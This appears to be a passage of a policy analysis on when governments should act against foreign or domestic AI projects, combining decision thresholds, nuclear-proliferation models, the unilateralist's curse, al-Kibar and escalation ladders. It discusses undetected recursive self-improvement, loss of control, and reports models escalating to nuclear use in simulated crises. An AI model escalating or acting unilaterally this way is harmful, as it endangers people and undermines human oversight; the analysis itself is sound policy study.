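If the window for action is certain to stay open, the government should keep its bounds far apart, because it loses nothing by gathering more evidence. If the window has a 3 percent chance of closing each month, the government does best to wait for a lead of three reports. At 10 percent, it should decide after a single report, even though it will then strike a third of harmless projects and spare a third of dangerous ones. Above about 17 percent, it should strike at once for the original gain of 4.

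A government that knows when the window will close can start with wide bounds and narrow them as the date approaches. At its last opportunity, the bounds meet at the ordinary threshold of 33 percent, because it can no longer wait for more evidence.

These figures are valid only if the reports are independent. A government whose reports all came from one informant could reach its upper bound by counting the same mistake several times.

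### Waiting for a rival to get close to the bomb

Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, apply similar reasoning to a state that watches a rival's nuclear program. The rival has to complete two stages. In each period it has a fixed chance of finishing its current stage, and it can sometimes finish both in the same period. The observer receives accurate reports on which stage the rival has reached, but in many periods no report arrives. If the rival gets the bomb, everyone knows immediately and the balance of power shifts in its favor. Until then, the observer can either start a war, which harms both sides, or offer the rival a peaceful division of whatever they are disputing.

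When the shift in power would be small compared with the cost of war, the observer tolerates the program. Otherwise it waits at first, but attacks as soon as it learns the rival has reached the second stage. It may also attack without such a report, because its suspicion grows with each period without news. News that the rival is still in the first stage resets the suspicion to zero, so a crisis can build and then fade without a war.

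How suspicious the observer should become depends on the speed of the two stages. Suppose the rival has a 20 percent chance per period of finishing the first stage and a 10 percent chance of finishing the second. After ten periods without news, Bas and Coe's formula gives an 80 percent probability that the rival has reached the second stage. If the chances are instead 10 percent for the first stage and 20 percent for the second, the probability is only 36 percent and never rises above 44 percent, because a rival that had reached the shorter second stage would probably have the bomb by now, and everyone would know. A government watching an AI project could not reassure itself this way, because the owner of a superintelligence might keep it secret.

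The observer can make two mistakes: starting a "mistaken" war, in which it attacks on suspicion while the rival is still in the first stage, or allowing surprise proliferation, in which the rival gets the bomb before the observer acts. The table compares an observer that attacks after one silent period with one that attacks only on proof, when the rival has a 20 percent chance of finishing the first stage and a 10 percent chance of finishing the second.

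| When the observer attacks | Chance of a report each period | Rival gets the bomb | Mistaken war | War against a second-stage program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one silent period | 30% | 3% | 74% | 24% |
| After one silent period | 60% | 4% | 62% | 35% |
| Only on proof | 30% | 27% | 0% | 73% |
| Only on proof | 60% | 16% | 0% | 84% |

With better intelligence, the impatient observer starts fewer mistaken wars, but the rival is slightly more likely to get the bomb. When a report correctly places the program in the first stage, the observer holds back, and the rival may then finish both stages before the next report. The patient observer catches more programs in the second stage with better intelligence, so the rival is less likely to get the bomb.

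In the full model, the observer chooses how long to wait. A larger shift in power or a less damaging war makes it less patient, which leads to more mistaken wars. Better intelligence usually makes it more patient. A rival that can develop the bomb much faster is generally less likely to get it, because the observer attacks early enough to more than offset the rival's speed. Mistaken wars then become more common. If the same holds for AI, faster research would make observers quicker to attack on weak evidence.

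The historical record gives the model some support. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* summarizes Bas and Coe's analysis of 219 cases. The chance of a preventive attack was about 6 percent when intelligence put a nuclear program less than four years from success, and 1.9 percent when success looked further away. Governments were more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack when success looked less than four years away. Bas and Coe made some assumptions where records are still secret, for example that the United States or Israel seriously considered attacking Iran in 2003 and 2005. They report that their results hold without these cases.

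States tend to wait, but waiting may not serve them well. In Kreps and Fuhrmann's record of attacks on nuclear programs, the successful ones came early.

The observer's task is also easier in the model than it would be with AI. The rival in the model always wants the bomb, so a mistaken war is one that comes too early. Many AI projects would never become dangerous, and attacking one of them would have no benefit at any time. Reports about AI may also be false. *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe 2012), which includes an earlier version of the model, explains that the model leaves out containment and limited strikes, so every attack is a full war that settles the dispute. A government that can only delay an AI project gains less by attacking.

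Bas and Coe divide time into periods because they think a government that has decided to tolerate a program will turn to other matters until new intelligence arrives or enough time has passed. That is reasonable for nuclear programs, which usually take years, but an AI project might pass through its most dangerous stage before the government reviews it again.

### How long the window might be

In AI, the closest equivalent to the last step before a bomb is what Hendrycks and Khoja call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. A government that waited for proof of one would have to act before the recursion produced superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja report that David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, argues that reaching superintelligence this way could take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. They reply that most projections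 put it at months to years.

How long recursive self-improvement takes largely determines whether waiting for proof can work. Suppose intelligence agencies have an 8 percent chance each week of discovering that a recursion is under way, and the government stops it as soon as they do. By Bas and Coe's formula, a recursion that takes two weeks on average would reach superintelligence undetected 93 percent of the time. The figure is 33 percent for an average of six months and 11 percent for two years. Real governments would do worse, because they also need time to check the report, agree on a response and carry it out.

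*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that a frightened government that learned its rival was close to superintelligence would have to choose between waiting for clearer information and attacking based on what it knew. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that if a recursion comes too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, inspections and other forms of transparency could help states enforce an earlier red line with a wider safety margin. Their reply holds even if Abecassis is right about the speed of a recursion, but states would have to set up the inspections beforehand.

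Nobody has observed a full recursion, so both sides rely on forecasts. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from the AI evaluation organization METR, notes that some economic models predict many years of progress compressed into months once AI agents automate AI research. There is now some evidence about the period before a recursion, when AI systems help human researchers but do not replace them.

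METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

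The estimate is uncertain. METR's main calculation gives a speedup of 1.9 times, but other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers reduces the figure to 1.4. METR says it would not be surprised by a true value near 1.3 or 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and it is unclear how well the result carries over to more complex work.

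Faster progress leaves a government less time to watch a project before it becomes dangerous. Suppose a project would need two years to become dangerous at the old pace. At twice the pace it would need one year, and at three times the pace eight months. If the pace is already double and doubles again over the next year, the project would need about nine months. A government that gets one report a month and waits for a lead of four would still be undecided after two years in 5 percent of cases, after one year in 26 percent, and after eight months in 46 percent. To decide in time, it would have to accept weaker evidence or get reports more often.

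Some readers of METR's assessment expect much less time. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, similarly thinks that AI may be less than a year from fully improving itself, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or progress could meet an obstacle. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but that is weaker than evidence that the acceleration will compound.

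So far the speedup has developed over months, which fits Hendrycks and Khoja's expectation better than Abecassis's. But they disagree about what would happen once AI systems no longer had to wait for human researchers, and the speedup so far gives little evidence about that.

The assessment also suggests that a warning sign can be easy to miss even from inside a company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July 15 models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold at the time. Another threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is met when progress reaches twice its earlier pace, plausibly because of AI. The company first told investors that it "may imminently meet" this second threshold. In an amended securities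 filing on November 10, it said it had done so, based on what it expected from future models. Cotra had already concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had crossed it.

A foreign intelligence agency would have much less access than METR, which spent eleven weeks inside a cooperative company and still could not say whether progress had sped up slightly or almost tripled. If Abecassis is right, a recursion could be over before a similar investigation was half finished. A government that takes this possibility seriously would have to watch for earlier signs, such as AI systems doing a growing share of a developer's research. Those signs would leave more time to respond, but many harmless projects would show them too.

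## Several deciders and a target that reacts

Several governments may be able to attack the same AI project, and the most alarmed of them can then decide for all. The project's owner also knows that others are watching and will change its plans in response.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines groups in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. Even if all the members are unbiased and want only the common good, the group will act too often, because a single member who overestimates the benefits is enough to make it act. This problem, the unilateralist's curse, resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value.

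Suppose five governments watch a foreign AI project. Each has its own warning method with a 90 percent hit rate and a 10 percent false-alarm rate, the methods' errors are independent, and each government strikes if its method raises an alarm. A harmless project escapes only if all five methods stay silent, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. At least one government therefore strikes a harmless project 41 percent of the time. For N governments with a false-alarm rate of f, the chance is

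1 − (1 − f)^N

If the governments agree to strike only when at least three of the five methods raise an alarm, they strike 0.9 percent of harmless projects and 99 percent of dangerous ones.

The table compares several rules, using the costs in the running example and a base rate of 10 percent. At that base rate, an alarm raises the probability of danger to 50 percent, so a government watching alone would be right to strike. The last column gives the expected gain over never striking, assuming a strike has the same costs and benefits however many governments take part.

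| Who decides | Strikes a harmless project | Misses a dangerous project | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 41% | 0.001% | −3.4 |
| One government for all | 10% | 10% | 1.8 |
| At least two of five | 8% | 0.05% | 2.5 |
| At least three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% | 3.8 |
| At least four of five | 0.05% | 8% | 3.7 |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% | 2.4 |

Five well-meaning governments that act separately do worse here than if none of them ever struck. If a strike requires three votes, they gain almost as much as the 4 they would get from perfect knowledge.

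A simple majority is not always the best rule. If the base rate is 2 percent, a vote of three to two leaves the probability of danger at 15.5 percent, because the two methods that raised no alarm cancel two of the three that did. In that case, the group should require four votes.

Bostrom and colleagues use a model in which each agent estimates the value of acting, with a random error. If acting would do harm equal to one standard deviation of that error, a lone agent will wrongly act 16 percent of the time, while at least one member of a group of four will do so about half the time. To compensate, each agent in a group should require a larger estimated benefit before acting. In one version of the model, a lone agent should act on any positive estimate, but each of four agents should act only if their estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero.

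A government that cannot talk to the others can make a similar correction by assuming that its own decision is the one that matters. In the example, its decision matters only when the other four methods have found nothing, and the probability of danger is then about 0.015 percent, not 50 percent. But if every government reasoned this way, none would strike. Governments that all follow the same policy and cannot communicate do best if each strikes on about one alarm in five, for a gain of 0.8. They would do better to choose one government arbitrarily and let it decide. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even letting the tallest person decide would lift the curse.

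The LessWrong post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse affects only agents who fail to allow for it, and that people are wrong to treat it as a flaw in any group of agents. The example partly supports this, since governments that allow for the curse turn a loss of 3.4 into a gain of 0.8. But they still forgo most of what they could gain by voting.

Another objection, which Bostrom and colleagues concede has some force, is that much progress began with dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may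 have kept unilateral action below the ideal level in the past. The objection seems weaker for missile strikes than for leaks and unpopular research, because people can't opt out of a war the way they can criticize or ignore a dissident's ideas.

### Shared intelligence and vetoes

The benefit of voting depends on the voters making different mistakes, but allies often share intelligence. Suppose that half the time all five governments rely on the same source and so reach the same conclusion. Under the three-vote rule, the false-alarm rate then rises from 0.9 to 5.4 percent, the share of dangerous projects they miss rises by the same amount, and the gain falls to 2.8.

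If allied governments each have different evidence, pooling it before the vote will still improve everyone's judgment. But they should share their sources along with their conclusions, so that nobody counts the same report twice.

A veto causes the opposite problem. If all five governments must agree, they almost never strike a harmless project but miss 41 percent of dangerous ones, because the least worried government decides for all. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and give the United Nations Security Council as an example. The Council can authorize force only if none of its five permanent members vetoes it. China and the United States are permanent members, so each could veto action against its own AI projects.

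A coalition that wanted to act against such a project would have to decide elsewhere, and choosing the voters would be contentious. Limiting the vote to governments able to carry out a strike may tilt it toward action, since other governments may have chosen not to acquire the means because they thought such strikes unwise. Bostrom and colleagues also ask, without answering, whether everyone the decision affects should have a vote and whether to exclude a government that intends to act whatever the result. A voting rule doesn't help much if a government that loses the vote can strike anyway.

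### Al-Kibar

On September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in the desert of eastern Syria. *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) describes what American officials had known before the strike. They could not tell what the building was for from satellite images alone. In spring 2007 they obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, including some of the interior, and matched the windows and doors to the satellite images. The photographs showed a reactor much like the one North Korea used to make plutonium. It had no power lines and was poorly suited to research.

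The intelligence agencies had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that it was part of a weapons program. They had found no plant for extracting plutonium from the fuel and no sign of work on a bomb. The officials said they still believed the reactor was for weapons, because they could think of no other reason to build it. "Low confidence" described how much direct evidence they had, not how likely they thought the conclusion was.

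That distinction matters for any decision based on a threshold, because such a decision requires a probability. A president who hears "low confidence" may take it to mean "probably not". Analysts could avoid the confusion by giving both the probability and the strength of the evidence behind it.

President Bush wrote in his memoir that he told Israel he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies said it had a weapons program. He preferred diplomacy backed by the threat of force. According to Arab News, the memoir says Israel bombed the site after failing to persuade his administration to bomb it. The officials at the briefing said the two governments had shared intelligence and discussed their options, but Israel neither asked for nor received a "green light".

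Inspectors later supported the main finding. UPI's *Dair Alzour was nuclear, IAEA says* (2011) reports that the IAEA judged the building "very likely" to have been a reactor that Syria should have declared. After a new Syrian government let inspectors visit more sites in August 2026, the agency confirmed the reactor and found about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal, most of it reactor fuel made in Syria (Murphy, 2026). Reporters at the 2008 briefing had asked where Syria would get its fuel, and the officials had not answered. Even so, the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, said only that the design was well suited to making weapons material and that "intentions cannot be judged" (ABC News, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*).

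Israel and the United States had much the same evidence about al-Kibar but different amounts to lose, so it is not a clear case of the unilateralist's curse, in which agents with the same goals make different errors. Israel called a nuclear Syria a threat to its existence. If the United States had put the loss at 50 and Israel had put it at 200, with the other numbers as in the running example, the American threshold would have been 67 percent and the Israeli one 17 percent. At a 50 percent probability of a weapons program, Israel's decision to strike and the American decision not to would both have been right by each government's own standards.

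But other countries shared the risk created by Israel's decision. The American officials said they had kept quiet for months because publicity might have pushed Syria to retaliate and started a wider war. A government that ignores what others would suffer will strike too readily. In the running example, leaving out half the expected harm from war lowers the total harm counted against a strike from 20 to 12, and the threshold for striking from 33 to 20 percent.

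An American veto would have stopped the strike, though diplomacy might still have shut down the reactor. With AI, a coalition would probably also have weaker evidence, since photographs of a data center would show much less than photographs of a reactor.

### Hidden projects and mistaken attacks

The probability of danger, treated so far as a fact for the decider to estimate, also depends on what the target expects. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) studies a state that can shift the balance of power through a military investment, and a rival that can attack to stop it. If the rival can see the investment, the threat of attack deters the state from investing and there is peace. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to arm before the rival can stop it. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence, so it will sometimes attack a state that was not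 arming.

A simplified version with invented payoffs shows how this works for AI. A target decides whether to build a dangerous project in secret. Building costs it 50 and brings it a benefit of 100 if nobody attacks. A strike does 40 of damage whether or not the target is building, and also removes 60 percent of the benefit if it is. The watcher, a government, has the same losses and costs as in the running example. If the target builds, the watcher has some chance of finding proof, and it strikes if it does. It never finds false proof.

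If the watcher never struck without proof, the target would build whenever the chance of proof was below 50 percent. Always striking would remove the target's reason to build, and then the watcher would have no reason to strike, so the stable outcome is for both sides to act unpredictably.

| Chance of finding proof | Target builds | Watcher strikes if it finds no proof | Watcher strikes a harmless target |
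|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 83% | 56% |
| 20% | 38% | 75% | 46% |
| 40% | 45% | 50% | 27% |
| Above 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column gives the chance that the target is not building and the watcher attacks it. Better monitoring reduces that chance, but it also encourages secret building until it is good enough to deter the target completely. This happens because a search that finds nothing reassures the watcher more when monitoring is better, so the watcher strikes less often and the target takes more risks. Modest improvements in inspection could therefore have mixed results, even though good inspection would bring peace.

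When the watcher in this game strikes without proof, the probability of danger is exactly at the 33 percent threshold for striking, so two thirds of those strikes hit harmless targets. If strikes were 80 percent effective, the threshold would fall to 25 percent and three quarters of such strikes would hit harmless targets. Debs and Monteiro similarly conclude that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to launch it against a country that is not arming. They apply their theory to the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

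Other work suggests that such models are too pessimistic. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states can foresee shifts in power. Its states instead estimate these shifts from past and present capabilities. They can still go to war, but they do so less often than in the standard models because they keep revising their estimates.

The game also assumes that the target knows it is building something dangerous. That fits a government seeking dominance, but not a developer who wrongly believes its AI will stay under control, because the developer would not expect a threat against dangerous projects to apply to it. Deterrence might therefore reduce the danger of dominance but do little about the danger of losing control.

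### When each side fears the other will strike first

The economist Thomas Schelling described another way two sides can end up in a war neither wants. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he imagined a homeowner who goes downstairs with a gun to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may fear that the other will shoot out of fear, which gives each a reason to shoot first.

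Suppose two countries could sabotage or strike each other's AI projects. If both hold back, neither loses anything. A country loses 20 if it alone strikes, 60 if only its rival strikes, and 40 if they strike at the same time. If each is sure the other will hold back, both should hold back. But if either thinks the chance of an attack is above 50 percent, it should strike, even if it has no ambitions and believes its rival has none.

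Fear of attack can also reinforce itself by making attack more likely. Suppose 10 percent of governments would strike regardless, and every 10 percentage points in the expected chance of attack would lead another 5 percent to strike. If governments expected a 10 percent chance, the real chance would be 15 percent. Governments that foresaw this would be more afraid, and the chance would keep rising until it settled at 20 percent. If every 10 points led another 8 percent of governments to strike, it would settle at 50 percent.

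*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* predicts a similar problem if rivals threaten to sabotage each other's AI. Nobody would know when a project was about to become decisive, so each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A country that reached superintelligence might also be able to block a strike, which would give its rival another reason to strike early.

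During the Cold War, Schelling argued that both sides would be safer if their weapons could survive a surprise attack, because neither would gain much by striking first. The equivalent for AI would be backup copies and dispersed data centers. But those would also protect a project that really was dangerous, so measures that calm a crisis between rivals can make preventive action less effective.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a sequence of games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by sabotaging the other, regardless of what the other does, but both would do better if they cooperated. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, with the American payoff first.

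| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **The United States sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Root then adds "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough in AGI might produce, repeated rounds of play, and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Each makes the competition fiercer and less stable. In other games, repeated play often helps players cooperate, because each can punish the other later. With the payoffs in the table, the threat to sabotage forever after a betrayal is enough to sustain cooperation if both countries care about each round at least a third as much as the one before. But if one successful attack left the victim permanently unable to respond, the attacker could collect 4 in every round, and cooperation would no longer be worthwhile.

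The final version of Root's model adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of the technology. These could give both countries a reason to cooperate in limiting AGI. Suppose each country's decision to sabotage lowers both payoffs in the table by r, perhaps because it makes the other side hurry. When r is more than 1, each country does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. But both governments would have to believe the shared danger is that large. If one of them put r at 0.5, it would still choose sabotage.

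Root's results follow from assuming two players, each a single actor that knows the payoffs. They show how the possibility of preemption can make a rivalry more dangerous, but a government cannot use them to estimate how likely an attack is.

### How a leading state could reassure its rivals

A country that fears a preventive attack can try to lower its rivals' estimate of the danger. Suppose a rival thinks there is an 80 percent chance that AI could give a country decisive dominance, an 80 percent chance that the United States would be that country, and an 80 percent chance that the United States would then use its dominance to destroy the rival's independence. Together these give a 51 percent probability of danger, enough to justify the strike in the running example. If the United States could lower only the last figure to 50 percent, the probability of danger would fall to 32 percent and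 the strike would no longer be worthwhile. Reassurance may therefore work even if it is incomplete, as Patell and Guest argue.

Promises of restraint are hard to believe when a state could gain so much by breaking them, and signals that work in other disputes may fail for the same reason. A state can often show sincerity by making a sacrifice that an insincere state would not make. But an aggressive state on the way to dominance has even more to gain from avoiding an attack than a restrained one does, so it will readily make the same sacrifice and wait. Public promises are more useful because breaking them damages a state's reputation, but a dominant state might not care about its reputation, and its voters might not punish it.

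Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures that would each probably be too weak alone. The United States could keep talking to its rivals, appoint officials known for restraint, and give Congress more control over first strikes and covert action. It could also have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how their AI systems should behave. Some of these steps could backfire. For example, new rules for AI-derived weapons might be taken as a sign that such weapons were close.

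A more radical proposal is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise and attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. That penalty would not depend on anyone's opinion of the United States. But if the United States already had powerful AI, the chips might be worth little to it, and it might be able to take them back by force. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

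They also consider building AI systems that would refuse to help with such an attack. Developers cannot yet make systems refuse reliably, and rivals would need to know that no secret system lacked the same limits. Showing that would require intrusive inspections. These would also help with the problem Debs and Monteiro describe, since a rival that could find secret projects would have less reason to attack on suspicion.

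### AI systems as advisers and deciders

Governments may ask AI systems to assess a foreign project or recommend a response. They could easily run five copies of a model and treat their agreement as a majority vote, but the copies may share the same mistakes. At a base rate of 10 percent and with the error rates used above, alarms from five independent analysts would raise the probability of danger to 99.98 percent. Alarms from five copies that always make the same mistakes would raise it only to 50 percent, the same as a single alarm. Rephrasing the question for each copy might reveal answers that depend on the wording, but not a blind spot that all the copies share.

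Using models from different companies only partly protects against shared errors. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, evaluated more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. A government should therefore use cases with known answers to test how often its models are wrong on the same cases before it counts them as separate votes.

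Models also differ in how readily they recommend force. In 2025, Benjamin Jensen and colleagues at CSIS gave seven models 400 foreign policy scenarios written by experts. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama models recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models often recommended less forceful action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. A government that chooses an AI adviser may therefore be choosing a threshold for action without knowing it. It could reduce that risk by asking the model only for probabilities and leaving officials to weigh the harm of a false alarm against that of a missed threat.

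*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, describes a more elaborate simulation with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly all of them. The models responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying, and none surrendered or gave in completely. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. This is worrying because a government considering preventive action may believe that its chance to act is about to disappear.

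These experiments show that models can escalate in a simulated crisis, and that their choices depend on the model and on how researchers set up the game. They are poor evidence of how often a model would recommend a mistaken strike in reality, because no lives were at stake and the models may have recognized a game and played to win. Researchers also did not ask the models whether a particular AI project was dangerous, so the results give neither a hit rate nor a false-alarm rate. To measure those, researchers would need many cases with known answers that the models had not seen. Al-Kibar would be a bad test case because its outcome is probably in a model's training data.

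Giving AI systems the power to act would bring back the unilateralist's curse on a larger scale. Suppose a government let each of 1,000 agents launch cyberattacks on its own judgment. If each had an independent 0.1 percent chance of wrongly attacking a given harmless project, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one attacked it. If the agents were copies of one model with the same blind spots, false alarms would be rarer, but hundreds of agents might act on the same false alarm at once. Requiring several copies to agree would not prevent such an attack, so at least one vote would have to come from someone who had examined the original evidence without relying on the model.

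## Matching the severity of action to the strength of the evidence

In the running example, the government has mostly had two options, a missile strike or nothing. In practice, a government can usually also ask for an inspection, and it can order a pause if the project is at home or try to negotiate one if it is abroad. These steps prevent less of the loss from a dangerous project, but they do far less harm if the project is harmless.

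### Three actions compared

Suppose an inspection costs 0.1 and removes 10 percent of the loss, perhaps because the owner fixes the most obvious problems before the inspectors arrive. A pause costs 2 and removes 40 percent, while the strike still costs 20 and removes 60 percent. By the threshold formula, the inspection is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above 1 percent, the pause when it is above 5 percent, and the strike when it is above 33 percent.

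Those thresholds compare each action with doing nothing. A government that can choose among all three also has to compare them with each other. Replacing action A with a more severe action B pays when

p > (cost of B − cost of A) / [(effectiveness of B − effectiveness of A) × L]

A pause costs 1.9 units more than an inspection and prevents 30 more units of loss if the project is dangerous, so it is better than an inspection when the probability of danger is above about 6 percent. A strike costs 18 units more than a pause and prevents only 20 more units of loss, so it is better than a pause only when that probability is above 90 percent. The table gives the expected gain from each action compared with doing nothing.

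| Probability of danger | Inspection | Pause | Strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.2 | −0.8 | −18.2 |
| 15.5% (one alarm) | 1.5 | 4.2 | −10.7 |
| 40% | 3.9 | 14 | 4 |
| 62% (two independent alarms) | 6.1 | 22.8 | 17.2 |
| 95% | 9.4 | 36 | 37 |

At 62 percent, the strike is much better than doing nothing, but the pause is better than both. An official who argues for a strike by pointing out how bad it would be to do nothing has not shown that a strike is better than a pause.

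The 90 percent threshold is sensitive to the inputs because the strike and the pause differ so little in effectiveness. If the pause removed 30 percent of the loss instead of 40, the threshold would fall to 60 percent. If the chance of war were 10 percent instead of 20, the strike would cost 12, and the threshold against the original pause would fall to 50 percent. A strike less than 58 percent effective would be worse than the pause even if the project were certain to be dangerous.

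Milder options also change what counts as a mistake. Take the 100 foreign projects and the two independent warning methods from the earlier example.

| Result | Probability of danger | Best action | Share of harmless projects | Share of dangerous projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0.03% | None | 81% | 1% |
| One alarm | 2% | Inspection | 18% | 18% |
| Two alarms | 62% | Pause | 1% | 81% |

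A government that could only strike or do nothing would strike after two alarms and miss 19 percent of the dangerous projects, for an expected gain of about 45 across all 100 projects. With all three options, it would never strike on this evidence and would leave only 1 percent of the dangerous projects alone. It would act against far more harmless projects, but nearly all of those would face only an inspection. The expected gain would rise to about 61.

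### When the milder step is unavailable or gives a warning

The option of a pause raises the threshold for using force only if the government can get the owner to pause. If the owner is sure to refuse, the government has to compare a strike with an inspection, and the strike is better above 40 percent. If the owner also refuses inspections, the threshold returns to 33 percent. A government can usually enforce a pause on a company in its own territory, so it will rarely have a good case for destroying a domestic project, but it cannot force a rival state to pause.

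Asking the owner for a pause first does little harm if the government can still strike after a refusal. But the request may warn the owner, who can then copy the model or move the work. Suppose the probability of danger is 60 percent, so that a strike now would gain 16 and a pause would gain 22. Suppose also that a dangerous owner is as likely to agree as a harmless one. If an owner who refuses has time to reduce the effectiveness of a later strike from 0.6 to 0.5, the government should ask first only if it thinks the owner is more than 50 percent likely to agree. If effectiveness would fall to 0.3, a later strike would no longer be worthwhile, and the government should ask first only if it thinks agreement is more than 73 percent likely.

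Even an inspection can backfire, because requesting one can give a dangerous owner the chance to hide the project. The inspection in the example removes 10 percent of the loss. If a later pause would have removed 40 percent, and the request gives the owner a one in four chance of hiding the project from that pause, the request does as much harm as good, since a quarter of 40 percent is 10 percent.

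These exceptions are easy to abuse. Anyone who wants a strike can claim that the owner would refuse a pause or use the time to hide, so that claim needs its own evidence.

### Escalation ladders and red lines

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree on something like this sequence in advance. Under their version of MAIM, a state that objects to a rival's project would start with mild interference to show its discomfort, then make clear which developments would lead to harsher action. If the rival responded by hardening its data centers and rejecting talks and transparency, other states would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions" and could consider more serious steps.

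That confirmation may be weak evidence, because a government on the ladder could provoke the behavior it then treats as proof. Suppose 90 percent of dangerous projects and 30 percent of harmless ones would harden their sites. Hardening would then triple the odds that a project is dangerous, raising a probability of 40 percent to 67 percent. But a harmless project that has just been sabotaged also has good reason to protect itself. If 80 percent of harmless projects would harden their sites after an attack, the same evidence would raise the probability only to 43 percent.

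A state using an escalation ladder also has to let its rival know what it objects to. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can deter even if nobody can trace an act of sabotage, because owners will still fear it. This may be true of deterrence in general, but an owner who mistakes sabotage for a hardware fault won't learn which activity prompted it. Mild interference would therefore work better as a warning if a diplomat explained it.

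Critics at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that an owner has little reason to give in to the threat, because giving in means losing the program, which is about what the owner would lose in an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threats could still steer a determined rival toward less dangerous methods and make it spend money on protection. Their answer works best for a narrow demand, such as not letting AI systems design their successors without human involvement, because the owner can agree and still keep the rest of the program, which a demand to stop all advanced AI work would not allow.

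The two sides also disagree about whether states can identify a point at which to act. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as a red line, but they accept that "AGI" is too vague to serve as one. They give two examples to support the argument that an ambiguous line can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down the US power grid, even though nobody has defined "sufficiently". Laws also rely on vague words such as "reasonable".

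The grid example is weak evidence because rivals may have had other reasons not to attack the grid. The legal comparison is incomplete because a judge hears both sides before deciding what was reasonable, whereas a state that enforces its own red line decides alone and often in secret. A vague red line may discourage a rival from coming close to it, but it also makes it easier for the enforcer to act on a false alarm.

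In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND expects superintelligence to emerge from many small steps, at different times in different fields, so he doubts that there will be any single moment when an attack makes sense. If he is right, a series of small responses suits the problem better than one red line. But Mazarr also doubts that a strike, the most severe response, is feasible. He and his colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, consider the data centers very vulnerable. In the example, a strike has to be at least 58 percent effective before it can be better than a pause, so the disagreement about whether strikes would work may matter more than the one about red lines.

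### Accepting, negotiating or coercing

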